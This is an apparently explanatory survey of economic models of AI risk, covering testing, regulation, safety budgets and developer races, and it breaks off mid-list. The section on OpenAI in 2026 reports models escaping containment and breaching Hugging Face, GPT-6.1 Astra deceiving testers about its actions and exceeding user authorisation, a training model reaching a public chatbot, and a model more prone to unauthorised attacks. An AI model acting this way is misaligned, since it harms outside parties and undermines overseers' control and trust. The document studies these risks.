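If a government can reverse adoption, the chance to learn about a danger by using the technology is never a reason to adopt less. If adoption is permanent, that chance makes an optimistic government more cautious and may lead a mildly pessimistic one to try the technology. For example, with a 20% chance of harm, using the technology everywhere would be profitable on average, but the government should keep it out of a third of the economy so that it has something left to protect if the technology proves harmful. If the government can learn from a laboratory study instead, it has a reason to delay permanent adoption, but the study doesn't change what it should do in the first period if adoption can be reversed.

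Learning by use helps only if somebody can act on bad news. With a 35% chance of harm, a government committed to using the technology in both periods would lose 8 on average, while one that can stop after the first would gain 2.5. The difference of 10.5 comes from the 35% chance of avoiding a second-period loss of 30. If the first-period harm were human extinction, there would be no second period in which to stop, so the ability to stop would be worth nothing. Gans focuses mostly on harms with precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks.

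Gradual use can still reveal a very large danger if a little use does only a little harm. This is plausible for misinformation, which does more damage as more people see it. Gradual use would not help with a system that could do all of its harm from a single copy.

Gans points out that laboratory studies can find a technology's direct effects but may miss what happens when many people change their behaviour in response to it. A social media algorithm, for example, might look harmless in a short study but have serious effects once it is in general use. A developer may therefore be able to find some dangers before release but have to watch for others afterwards.

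### Testing on a few people

A limited trial is a compromise between a laboratory study and a full release. Guerreiro and colleagues ask when a developer would choose to run one. Their term "beta testing" covers both trials with a small group of users and red teaming, in which experts look for ways to make the system misbehave.

Their developer first compares the price people will pay for the system with its own share of the expected harm. If the price is higher, it releases the system to everyone immediately. Otherwise, it loses money on each user on average, but it may still want to run a trial with a few users to learn more about the system. If the system turns out to be better than expected, the developer can release it to everyone, and if not, it can withdraw it.

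Suppose there are a million potential users and each test user costs the developer 50. Knowing the result would be worth 0.50 per potential user, or 500,000 in total. A trial with 10,000 people would certainly produce a result, and in smaller trials the chance of a result is proportional to the square root of the number of people, so m people give a chance of √(m/10,000). The developer's expected gain is

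500,000 × √(m/10,000) − 50m

which is highest when m is 2,500. Such a trial has a one in two chance of producing a result and is worth 125,000. If each test user cost 100, the best trial would have only 625 people.

In the paper, a government that counted the harm to everyone would run a smaller trial than the developer, because the trial itself exposes the public to the system. More testing of this kind is therefore not necessarily safer. At lower levels of expected harm, the developer releases the system to everyone without a trial, even though the government would have wanted one first.

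Guerreiro and colleagues describe testing as a response to uncertainty. In their model, harm is the square of a misalignment that averages zero, so expected harm equals the variance of the misalignment. Greater uncertainty therefore raises expected harm and is not a mean-preserving spread of harm. Part of the reason for testing a more uncertain system first is that it is more harmful on average.

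Economists often recommend taxing a company for the harm it does to others. This works in the model if the developer and the regulator have the same beliefs, but Guerreiro and colleagues assume developers are more optimistic. Suppose a release would earn a developer 50. The regulator expects it to do 100 of harm to others, while the developer expects only 20. If the developer has to pay for the actual harm afterwards, it still expects to make 30, so it releases the system.

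A tax of 100 in advance would prevent that release. But an optimistic developer also expects its trials to go well, so it values them more than the regulator does and runs them on too many people. The regulator could correct for this by adjusting the tax if it knew what the developer believed. If it has to ask, the developer has an incentive to feign pessimism, because the adjusted tax is lower for pessimists.

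Guerreiro and colleagues propose two rounds of approval instead. In the first, the regulator allows a full release or limits the size of a trial. After seeing the trial's results, it allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Because the regulator directly controls the size of the release, it doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs. Britain's financial regulator has used a similar arrangement since 2015 to let firms test new products on limited numbers of customers.

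The proposal achieves the best possible outcome in the model partly because the regulator's beliefs determine which outcome counts as best. If the developer is right to be optimistic, the regulator will block systems that would have done more good than harm. The regulator in the model also sees the results of every trial, but in practice the developer may run the trial itself and know much more than the regulator about how to interpret the results.

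### Improving a harmful technology

A developer that discovers its system is harmful doesn't always have to abandon it. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, considers two competing technologies. Either might be harmful, and people can find out only by using them. Each successful round of research adds the same amount to a technology's benefits without changing its harm.

Suppose each successful round of research adds 10 to a technology's value. Technology A has had one successful round and is now known to cause harm of 15, so using it now would lose 5, but using it after another successful round would gain 5. Technology B hasn't had a successful round yet, and after one it would be worth 10 minus its expected harm. If B has less than a one in three chance of causing harm of 15, researchers should concentrate on B. If the chance is higher, they should concentrate on A,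 which Gans calls doubling down on the harmful technology.

This works only for moderate harms. If the harm from A were 25, even a second successful round wouldn't make it worth using. It also depends on the harm staying the same as the technology improves. If harm grows in proportion to capability, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, a technology that does more harm than good will still do so after any amount of this research. Safety research differs because it aims to reduce the harm itself.

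Gans compares four ways for a government to respond to evidence that a technology is harmful. Liability for harm does at least as well as a tax on use, which does at least as well as a ban on use, which does better than a ban on research. The tax applies only to the technology already known to be harmful, so it can push people towards an alternative that nobody has tested. Liability applies to both technologies, so people also have to consider the unknown risks of the alternative. Gans thinks the case for prohibition is stronger when the harms are very large.

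Gans prefers liability, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues find that making developers pay after harm occurs doesn't work. Their conclusions differ because everyone in Gans's model has the same beliefs about the danger. Liability works well to make a company use what it knows about a risk, but it does much less to restrain a company that wrongly thinks there is no risk.

### Speed limits

A developer can learn both by waiting and by expanding use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two in one model. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. It may learn from each expansion and from the passage of time, and what it learns one way may change how it interprets what it learned the other way. For example, a side effect might become visible only after many people have used the technology for several years.

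The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too willing to take risks. It may bear only part of the losses, as a developer with capped liability does, or it may receive an especially large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company has learned or how much risk it is willing to take.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution, the regulator first works out how quickly it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It then sets that path as the cap on use and lets the company choose any level up to the cap, without taxes. The cap changes as the regulator learns more. In the example with a 20% chance of permanent harm, the regulator would cap use at 67% in the first period and remove the cap in the second unless harm had appeared.

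If the company goes as fast as the limit allows, the regulator gets the path it would have chosen anyway. If the company goes more slowly, it must have received news bad enough that the regulator would have held back too, because the company is more willing to take risks than the regulator. The regulator therefore does at least as well as it would by running the technology itself, whatever the company knows. No other policy offers a better guarantee in the worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator never has a reason to abandon later.

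The guarantee is modest because it depends on the regulator's own information, and a regulator that knows little may set the limit far too high or too low. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open how to measure the scale of an AI system and how to enforce a limit on it. But their model supports Guerreiro and colleagues' conclusion that a limit on quantity is more reliable than a tax when a regulator can't tell what a developer believes.

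A slower expansion may also give people time to reduce the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if research or new laws can make a harmful technology safe over time, and if this is harder at larger scales.

### What OpenAI learned in 2026

In their June 2026 draft, Koh and Sanguanmoo think, in hindsight, that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature. Their reasons are that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal. The government in Acemoglu and Lensman's model makes the same inference from years without significant harm.

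In July, OpenAI models escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that OpenAI had been testing the models' cybersecurity abilities, and that they reached outside systems while trying to complete the task.

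The models above mostly assume that a developer sees either nothing or the harm itself. The July breach was in between, because it harmed an outside company but was also a warning about what similar systems might do on a larger scale. Nobody can be sure that dangerous systems will usually produce such warnings first, but if they do, a developer has a better chance of learning in time than these models suggest.

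A different set of tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes giving inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off and said the model hadn't quite met the company's standard. OpenAI announced the decision on 28 September and planned to investigate the cause and keep working on the underlying model.

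A major developer shelved a model on safety grounds a few weeks before its planned launch, which Free Press Journal calls rare. Investigative spending is supposed to reveal dangers in time for such a decision, even this close to a launch.

This case is weaker evidence that developers will act on every kind of bad news. Much of the harm from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have fallen on OpenAI's customers, whom, as Trout points out, a developer already has some reason to protect. The public also knows about the results mainly from OpenAI. According to Free Press Journal, the original report didn't identify the two safety evaluations on which the model had done worse.

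Shelving a release also does not remove the dangers that arise before release. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model other than GPT-6.1 Astra reached a public chatbot during training, when it was supposed to be working offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other work involving tools for its most capable models. A pause like this reduces the danger but also interrupts the testing that would reveal more about it.

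Gans's laboratory study and the test in the worked example are both harmless. With AI agents that can act on other computers, a test is itself a small-scale use of the system and is only as safe as its containment. Simulations can help. According to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found, without touching any real systems, that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, was more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks.

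The larger the possible harm, the safer a test has to be. In the worked example with a 30% chance of danger, suppose the test itself might cause the harm when the danger is real. If the harm is 100, the test is worth running if the chance of causing it in that case is below about 43%. If the harm is 10,000 and protection still costs 40, the developer should protect the system without testing it unless that chance is below about 0.8%. A developer testing for the largest dangers therefore has to spend much more on containment before the test is worth running.

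## How much should be spent if nothing will be learned in time?

For the largest dangers, a safe test may be impossible, and the harm itself may be the first clear evidence. A developer or a government then has to set its safety budget without expecting to learn anything first, either by waiting or by spending, so the delay effect and the resolution effect both disappear. Uncertainty can still change the best budget, but only because of how harm shrinks as spending grows, or because people dislike risk.

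### When nobody knows how well the research works

The following result is a short derivation, not a finding from a published paper. Suppose a developer is indifferent to risk and counts all the harm it might cause. If it spends nothing on safety, a loss of L will happen with probability p. Spending s multiplies the expected loss by e^(−as), where a is safety productivity. The developer chooses s to minimise

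s + pL × E[e^(−as)]

If a is known, the last dollar should prevent one dollar of expected harm, so s = ln(apL)/a. If apL is below 1, even the first dollar isn't worth spending.

For a developer that is unsure about p and L, only the average of pL matters. If the two are independent, that is the average of p times the average of L. Suppose p is either 1% or 3%, L is either $10 billion or $30 billion, and all four combinations are equally likely. The average of pL is then 2% of $20 billion, or $400 million, so the developer should spend as much as it would if it knew that p was 2% and L was $20 billion.

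But if the uncertainties are linked, so that the larger loss always comes with the higher probability, the average of pL is $500 million. When a is 1 per $100 million, so that the first $100 million removes 63% of the risk, the best budget rises from $139 million to $161 million.

Uncertainty about a works differently. The last dollar prevents harm of pL × ae^(−as), and the second derivative of ae^(−as) with respect to a is

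s(as − 2)e^(−as)

This is negative when *as* is below 2, so a small spread in *a* makes the last dollar less valuable on average and lowers the best budget. When *as* is above 2, a small spread raises the best budget. When *as* equals 2, spending has removed 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%, of the risk.

The table compares a developer that knows a is 1 per $100 million with one that thinks a is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. This spread moves the turning point slightly, to about 89% of the risk removed.

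| Expected harm with no spending | Best budget if a is 1 | Share of risk removed | Best budget if a is 0.5 or 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $139 million | 75% | $125 million |
| $900 million | $220 million | 89% | $220 million |
| $2 billion | $300 million | 95% | $341 million |
| $10 billion | $461 million | 99% | $645 million |

With a small budget, plenty of risk remains whether the research works well or badly, and the developer loses more from the chance of a poor return than it gains from the chance of a good one. With a large budget, almost no risk remains if the research works well, so extra spending matters mainly if the research works badly, when the developer needs a lot more of it.

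Uncertainty about a never changes whether the first dollar is worth spending, because that depends only on the average of a, but it always makes the developer worse off. In the first row, the expected total of spending and remaining harm rises from $239 million to $263 million, even though the budget falls. Uncertainty made Pindyck's two projects more valuable because the firm could respond to what it learned, which this developer can't do.

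### When people dislike risk

For someone who dislikes risk, only the average value of p still matters, because expected utility is proportional to probability. Uncertainty about L now matters more, because a chance of losing 90 is worse than a ten times larger chance of losing 9.

This doesn't always mean that a cautious person should spend more on safety. Suppose someone with 100 has a 50% chance of losing 90 and can pay 8 to lower that chance to 40%. The payment reduces the expected loss by 9, so someone indifferent to risk should make it. But if they pay and the loss happens anyway, they have 2 left instead of 10, so someone with a relative risk aversion of 1 should refuse to pay.

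Martin Weitzman, who had helped derive the rule for funding research in stages, made a much stronger argument about dislike of risk in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), which considers catastrophes that are unlikely but have no clear upper limit. People have to estimate the distribution of possible damage from limited data, and allowing for errors in that estimate makes extreme damage more likely than if they knew the exact distribution, in which case its probability might fall quickly enough to ignore. This higher probability of extreme damage, called a "fat tail", remains even after people update on new evidence.

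Suppose there is a 1% chance that people's consumption will fall to a tenth of today's level, a 0.1% chance that it will fall to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance of a thousandth, and so on. With a relative risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. The first possibility therefore adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future, the second adds 10, and the third adds 100. The total has no limit, so people should be willing to give up almost everything today to make sure they have something left. Weitzman called the general result the Dismal Theorem.

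Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. These conditions concern the structure of the uncertainty and people's risk aversion, and the example depends on both. The total would be finite if each further tenfold fall were a thousand times less likely than the last, or if relative risk aversion were 0.5.

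The value of a dollar saved for the future would also be finite if consumption couldn't fall below some minimum. The dollar would be worth about 13 times as much as it would be without the risk if the minimum were a hundredth of today's level, and about 123 times as much if it were a thousandth. Nobody has good evidence about which minimum is right, so the theorem is more useful as a warning about models that ignore extreme outcomes than as a way to set a budget.

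It also applies poorly to human extinction, since nobody would be alive to use the money saved. The usual way to value a risk of death is by how much people will pay to avoid a small one, and that amount is finite.

### A share of national income

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes this approach. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up almost 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk.

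In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. If they spend a share x of GDP every year until the danger arrives, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. This is the same exponential as in the derivation, except that part of the risk remains however much people spend. In the main case, the danger arrives in ten years, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. People place no value on future generations.

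Jones finds that the best budget in this case is 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% instead of 1%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs at random from wide ranges.

| Simulated case | Average best budget | Runs with a budget of at least 1% of GDP | Runs with no spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk between 0 and 2% | 8.1% of GDP | 65.1% | 33.1% |
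| Same, with some value on future people | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Risk between 0 and 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is best in most of the scenarios. Spending nothing is best only in runs that combine a small risk with ineffective research.

However, the budgets in this January 2025 draft are too large by Jones's own valuation of a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It can lower the risk of death by at most half a percentage point, which is worth $50,000. The draft appears to count the protection from ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

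If the cost also covers ten years, the first dollar in the main case prevents only about 42 cents of harm, so the best budget is zero. The 15.8% budget is then right for a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% budget for a risk of 5%. A rough recalculation suggests that the best budget would be above zero in about 15% of simulation runs when the risk is between 0 and 2%, and in about half when it is between 0 and 10%.

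The case for a large budget therefore depends on the risk being higher than the 1% in Jones's main case. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and either would be high enough to justify a large budget. But the survey didn't ask specifically about the next ten years.

Jones finds the best budget separately for each simulation run, as though people knew how large the risk was and how well the research worked. A government doesn't know these things, so it has to choose one budget for all the possibilities.

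The average of the informed budgets can be a poor guide to that choice. In the earlier derivation, suppose a is 1 per $100 million and the expected harm is either $50 million or $750 million, with equal probability. A developer that knew the expected harm would spend nothing in the first case and $201 million in the second, an average of about $101 million. A developer that didn't know should spend $139 million, the best budget for the average harm of $400 million. Similarly, a government can't tell which run it is in, so the runs with no spending don't show that it has a one in three chance of being right to do nothing.

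Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (slides dated 2023, apparently by mistake) praises Jones for tackling an important question with little data, but raises several problems. One is that surveys about extinction may be biased by how they frame the question. Another is that safety spending is hard to separate from AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies build AI, whereas Jones's model treats AI development as given.

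Lashkari also asks whether people might be averse to ambiguity. In the extreme case, they would choose the budget that does best under the worst probabilities they consider possible. If they are unsure only about the size of the risk, this raises spending. In Jones's simulations, they would plan for a 2% risk instead of the average of 1%. But if they are also unsure whether safety research works at all, the worst case is a high risk that research can't reduce, so they would spend nothing.

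### Promising to limit the risk

A regulator may want to guarantee a level of safety rather than minimise expected cost. The lowest safety productivity it can't rule out then matters more than the average. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how low that productivity can be.

In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power between research that makes its models more capable, safety research, and serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard of every later model by e^(−S). This research produces protection over time, but the regulator has to commit to a rule before it knows how much protection it will provide.

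The numbers come mostly from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Development starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends 18 months later with one that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed, with 5% of computing power going to safety, the chance that people permanently lose control of AI during development is 75%. Gan sets safety productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that chance to 40%.

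The regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed about 0.05 a month. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might have taken the lead by then.

Both promises can be kept only if safety research is productive enough. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be at least 2.82 a month, which means a catastrophe after about 11 days on average. That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, a company that put all its computing power into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17.2 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay. If productivity is below 17.2/30, or 57%, of the assumed value, the company cannot keep both promises under any rule.

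Even at 57%, the company would have no computing power left to develop the model, so Gan also looks for a workable plan. In that plan, the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows the original development schedule a year late. Its computing power quadruples during the wait, so it can do the original capability research with an eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

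This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Gan's results don't show whether any plan would keep both promises if productivity is between 57% and 69% of the assumed value.

Better evidence about productivity reduces the loss that the promises impose on customers. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, the smallest loss to customers under a plan of this kind would be 4.1% of five years' value instead of 13%. A test of how well safety research works can therefore be valuable even if it reveals nothing about the danger.

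The plan relies on early safety research still being useful for later, much more capable models. If half of that knowledge became useless by then, productivity would have to be higher than assumed for the plan to work.

Slowing down can also increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research doesn't work. Under one of Gan's rules, the company has to keep most of its computing power for customers and safety, which delays the final model by a year. If the research produces no knowledge, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer operating each dangerous model.

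### Choosing an allocation in advance

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same scenario but fixes how much customers can lose rather than a promised maximum hazard. In the main case, they can lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

If the company keeps its allocation constant and takes the extra computing power from customers, it can raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If it does more of the safety research early, starting with over a third of its computing power, the risk falls to 51% with the same loss to customers. Early research protects against more of the danger still to come, and computing power is less valuable to customers before the models improve. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the early plan reduces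 it to 14%.

Those results assume that the regulator knows how safety research works. Gan then considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, and whether it also makes models more capable. The regulator must choose one constant allocation before it knows which possibility is true. It picks the allocation with the smallest worst-case shortfall, where the shortfall is measured against what the regulator could have achieved if it had known the true possibility.

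In the ten cases where safety research doesn't also advance capability, not knowing raises risk by at most 0.15 percentage points in the main case. When safety research does advance capability, the increase can reach 5.9 points. Such research speeds up development and so costs customers less, and a regulator that knew this in advance could have afforded more of it.

The 0.15 points are the difference between two constant allocations. They don't include the nearly 7 points the company gives up by keeping its allocation constant instead of starting with more safety research.

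The cost is small partly because the limit on customers' losses is fixed. In the derivation above, uncertainty about productivity changed how much to spend. Gan's regulator has already settled roughly that question and only decides how to use the budget. If safety research doesn't advance capability, its productivity doesn't affect which allocations fit the budget, and it barely changes their ranking in the cases Gan tried.

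A low-regret rule can still leave a high risk of catastrophe. In one case, where the danger continues after development ends, the chosen rule leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

Both papers are unreviewed, and their figures follow from a scenario built on judgments, not estimates, as Gan says. Gan also reports using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, then checking all of its output. The argument about the minimum productivity is simple enough to check by hand, but the values of 57% and 69% depend on the assumed danger, the growth of computing power and the returns to safety research, none of which anyone has measured well.

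### Spending a fund over time

A charitable funder faces a different problem, because it can invest money it doesn't spend on safety this year and use it, with any return, for safety later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model a funder that wants to raise the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well but doesn't know when AGI will arrive. The funder can spend on safety research or on gaining influence over the companies that develop AI.

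The table gives the average share of its capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. The years in the table are the dates by which AGI had an even chance of arriving.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% |

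Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3% a year and concluded that funders should spend faster. These percentages aren't comparable with Jones's. The model starts with $4 billion, so 15% of it is $600 million, while 1% of American GDP is nearly $300 billion.

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely to arrive soon, but for saving if it is likely to arrive late. This is probably because Cook and Corlouer assume that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as research and influence build up. The first dollars achieve little, later ones much more, and eventually returns fall again. A funder who can't yet afford to reach the steep part of the curve may do better to let the money grow. In their model, a funder with a tenth of the money should save more of it for this reason.

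With the exponential in Jones's model and in the derivation, the first dollar is always the most productive, so a smaller fund is no reason to delay. An S-shaped curve can also change the effect of uncertainty. As an extreme case, suppose safety research prevents a harm of 100 if the funder spends at least 20, and achieves nothing otherwise. A funder with 10 should spend nothing. If the amount required is either 5 or 35, with equal probability, the average is still 20, but the funder should spend 5 for a 50% chance of preventing the harm. Uncertainty raises spending here even though the funder has removed none of the risk so far, whereas it lowers small budgets in the exponential case.

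Cook and Corlouer also allow for a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is about to arrive, after which the funder can spend part of its remaining money in a last effort. In their model, this raises spending before the alarm, whereas other news that arrives from outside encourages saving. They describe the result as perhaps unexpected. It may occur because the last effort helps the funder reach the steep part of the curve, which makes earlier research more valuable.

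The spending rates depend on guesses about timelines, difficulty, returns on capital and how quickly extra spending loses its effect. Cook and Corlouer say they model other people's research poorly, which matters most if AGI is far away. They also assume that the funder's capital initially grows by 20% a year, and the best spending rate is lower when growth is slower. They published the model in October 2022 and named as one of the main funders the FTX Foundation, whose parent company went bankrupt the following month.

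## How do rivals change the value of waiting and testing?

Cook and Corlouer's funder could save its money for a better time without a rival taking its place. An AI developer that waits may lose customers to a rival that releases a similar system first. Rivals may also learn from each other's tests, which gives each a reason to let another pay for the testing.

### When waiting gives away the prize

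In McDonald and Siegel's model, a firm with no rivals waited until a project costing 100 was worth 200. Suppose instead that two firms can take the same project, that it is worth less than 100 today, and that whoever builds first gets all of it. If one firm plans to build when the project is worth 200, the other can build at 199 and gain 99. The first firm would then do better to build at 198, and so on. The undercutting stops only at 100, where building first gains nothing.

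Waiting no longer has any value for these two firms, so they build once the project is worth 100, however volatile its value is. Higher volatility would raise the threshold for a firm with no rival. If the firm that loses the race gets a tenth of the project's value, V, for free, winning yields 0.9V − 100 and losing yields 0.1V. These are equal when V is 125, so the firms wait until V reaches 125 instead of 100.

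Economists call this a pre-emption game. In *Option Exercise Games*, Grenadier (2002) found a similar effect in industries where firms can keep adding capacity. Competition leads these firms to invest when the NPV is barely above zero.

But rivals don't always hurry each other. Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, modeled two firms competing for a patent and found that both may wait longer than a single firm would, because neither wants to start a race.

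Suppose research costs 10 and the prize is worth 40 today. Next period the prize will be worth either 80 or nothing, each equally likely, and money then is worth a fifth less than money today. A firm with no rival gains 30 by starting now and 0.8 × 0.5 × (80 − 10) = 28 by waiting, so it should start. Now suppose there are two firms, the second joins as soon as the first starts, and each then has an even chance of winning. Each firm gains 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10 if they start now and 0.8 × 0.5 × (0.5 × 80 − 10) = 12 if both wait, so both should wait.

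This result depends on uncertainty about the prize. If the prize were certain to stay at 40, waiting would yield only 8 and the firms would start immediately. The result also depends on a rival being able to catch up. If the first firm to start were sure to win, starting first would yield 30, and the firms would be back in a pre-emption game.

*Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) models a single investor, so it leaves out this kind of race. The investor pays a constant amount each year to develop AGI, and at any time can launch it, continue or give up. The profit from launching jumps up after breakthroughs, such as the advances in deep learning in 2006, and down after backlashes, such as the one that followed a critical British report on AI in 1973.

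This investor can postpone the launch without losing the prize, but has to keep paying for research in the meantime. Spending 1 a year for 20 years adds up to about 31 by the launch date, including interest at 4%. Gries and Naudé conclude that the best amount of time and money to invest depends on how large and frequent the jumps are, and that AGI may be too slow and expensive for most private firms. Larger or more frequent jumps can also change the average profit, so this result isn't purely about uncertainty.

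### A catastrophe that hits both rivals

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts AGI into a race that only one side can win. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, and S the share of the value that goes to the loser. If it isn't safe, both sides lose D, whoever deployed it. The payoffs are

- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
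- coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. The developer should therefore deploy once V reaches I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.

Suppose V is 25, deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the loser earns nothing. If a catastrophe would cost each developer 100, deploying first yields 20 − 20 − 10 = −10 on average, and coming second yields −20. Each developer would rather deploy, although it expects to lose money. If a catastrophe would cost each of them 1,000, the payoffs are −190 and −200, and deploying is still better by 10.

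A developer that only wanted to avoid an expected loss would wait for V to reach 37.5 in the first case and 262.5 in the second. A developer with a rival deploys at 12.5 in both cases. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds in each case the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

A larger potential catastrophe can speed up deployment if each developer thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Deploying first is then better than letting the rival deploy first by 20 when D, the size of the catastrophe, is 100, and by 110 when D is 1,000.

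All of this assumes that the rival will certainly deploy if the developer doesn't. Suppose instead that the rival will deploy with probability q, and that otherwise nobody will. Waiting then costs q(1 − π)D on average, and with S at zero the developer should deploy only if

πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D

In the example, q has to be above 50% when D is 100 and above 95% when D is 1,000. So a larger shared catastrophe deters deployment unless the developer is sure that holding back will achieve nothing. If each developer expects the other to hold back, neither has a reason to deploy.

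Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which similarly found that restraint is stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in Tan's model the rival is already accelerating.

The cancellation also requires that arriving later doesn't make the rival's system safer. If the rival would deploy a year later with a 90% chance of being safe, the expected loss from waiting would be 100 when D is 1,000, compared with 190 from deploying now. Tan assumes that safety research improves the odds over time but compares the two payoffs at a single date, which leaves out this benefit of waiting.

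Tan predicts that a limited disaster won't slow the race, because it would only raise developers' estimates of D. But a disaster could also make a developer less sure that its rival will go ahead, and in the example even a small doubt matters when D is large.

Volatility doesn't appear in either of Tan's thresholds. The model includes a value that fluctuates as in McDonald and Siegel's, but Tan leaves for later research how much a firm gains by waiting for that value to change. The suicide region is therefore a result about competition rather than uncertainty.

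In earlier sections, a developer that bore more of the harm itself had more reason to be careful. In Tan's model, this is true only of harm the developer can avoid by holding back. Raising the loss it suffers no matter who deploys doesn't change its threshold for deploying, but a penalty that falls only on the developer that deploys an unsafe system raises it. When D is 100, a penalty of 200 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the value at which deployment breaks even for the two developers together. The penalty has to be twice D because each developer loses D.

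Nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin, so Tan considers the penalty more useful for disasters that people would survive. A developer would post the money in advance and forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. In the formula, however, the developer pays the penalty only if the system is unsafe, so the formula describes this scheme well only if the certificates are accurate.

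Sharing the prize would also make the developers willing to wait. If the loser received 40% of the value, they would again wait until V reached 62.5. If the loser received 50%, neither developer would gain anything by going first.

### Slowing down together

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would voluntarily slow down, if each can see the other's progress and respond to it. They wrote the paper after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower AI development and the heads of several rival companies voiced support.

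Each firm can develop at any speed up to a maximum, and can pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the more advanced firm stays level with safety research, there is no danger. If it gets ahead, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

Suppose that a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety research moves half as fast. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by about 5%. When the hazard is constant, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give three cases:

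- If the hazard of racing is below 5% a year, the extra growth is worth the danger, and the firms can't sustain a slower pace.
- Between 5% and 10%, both would prefer to slow down together, but racing can also persist. A firm that slowed down while its rival raced would give up 10 percentage points of growth.
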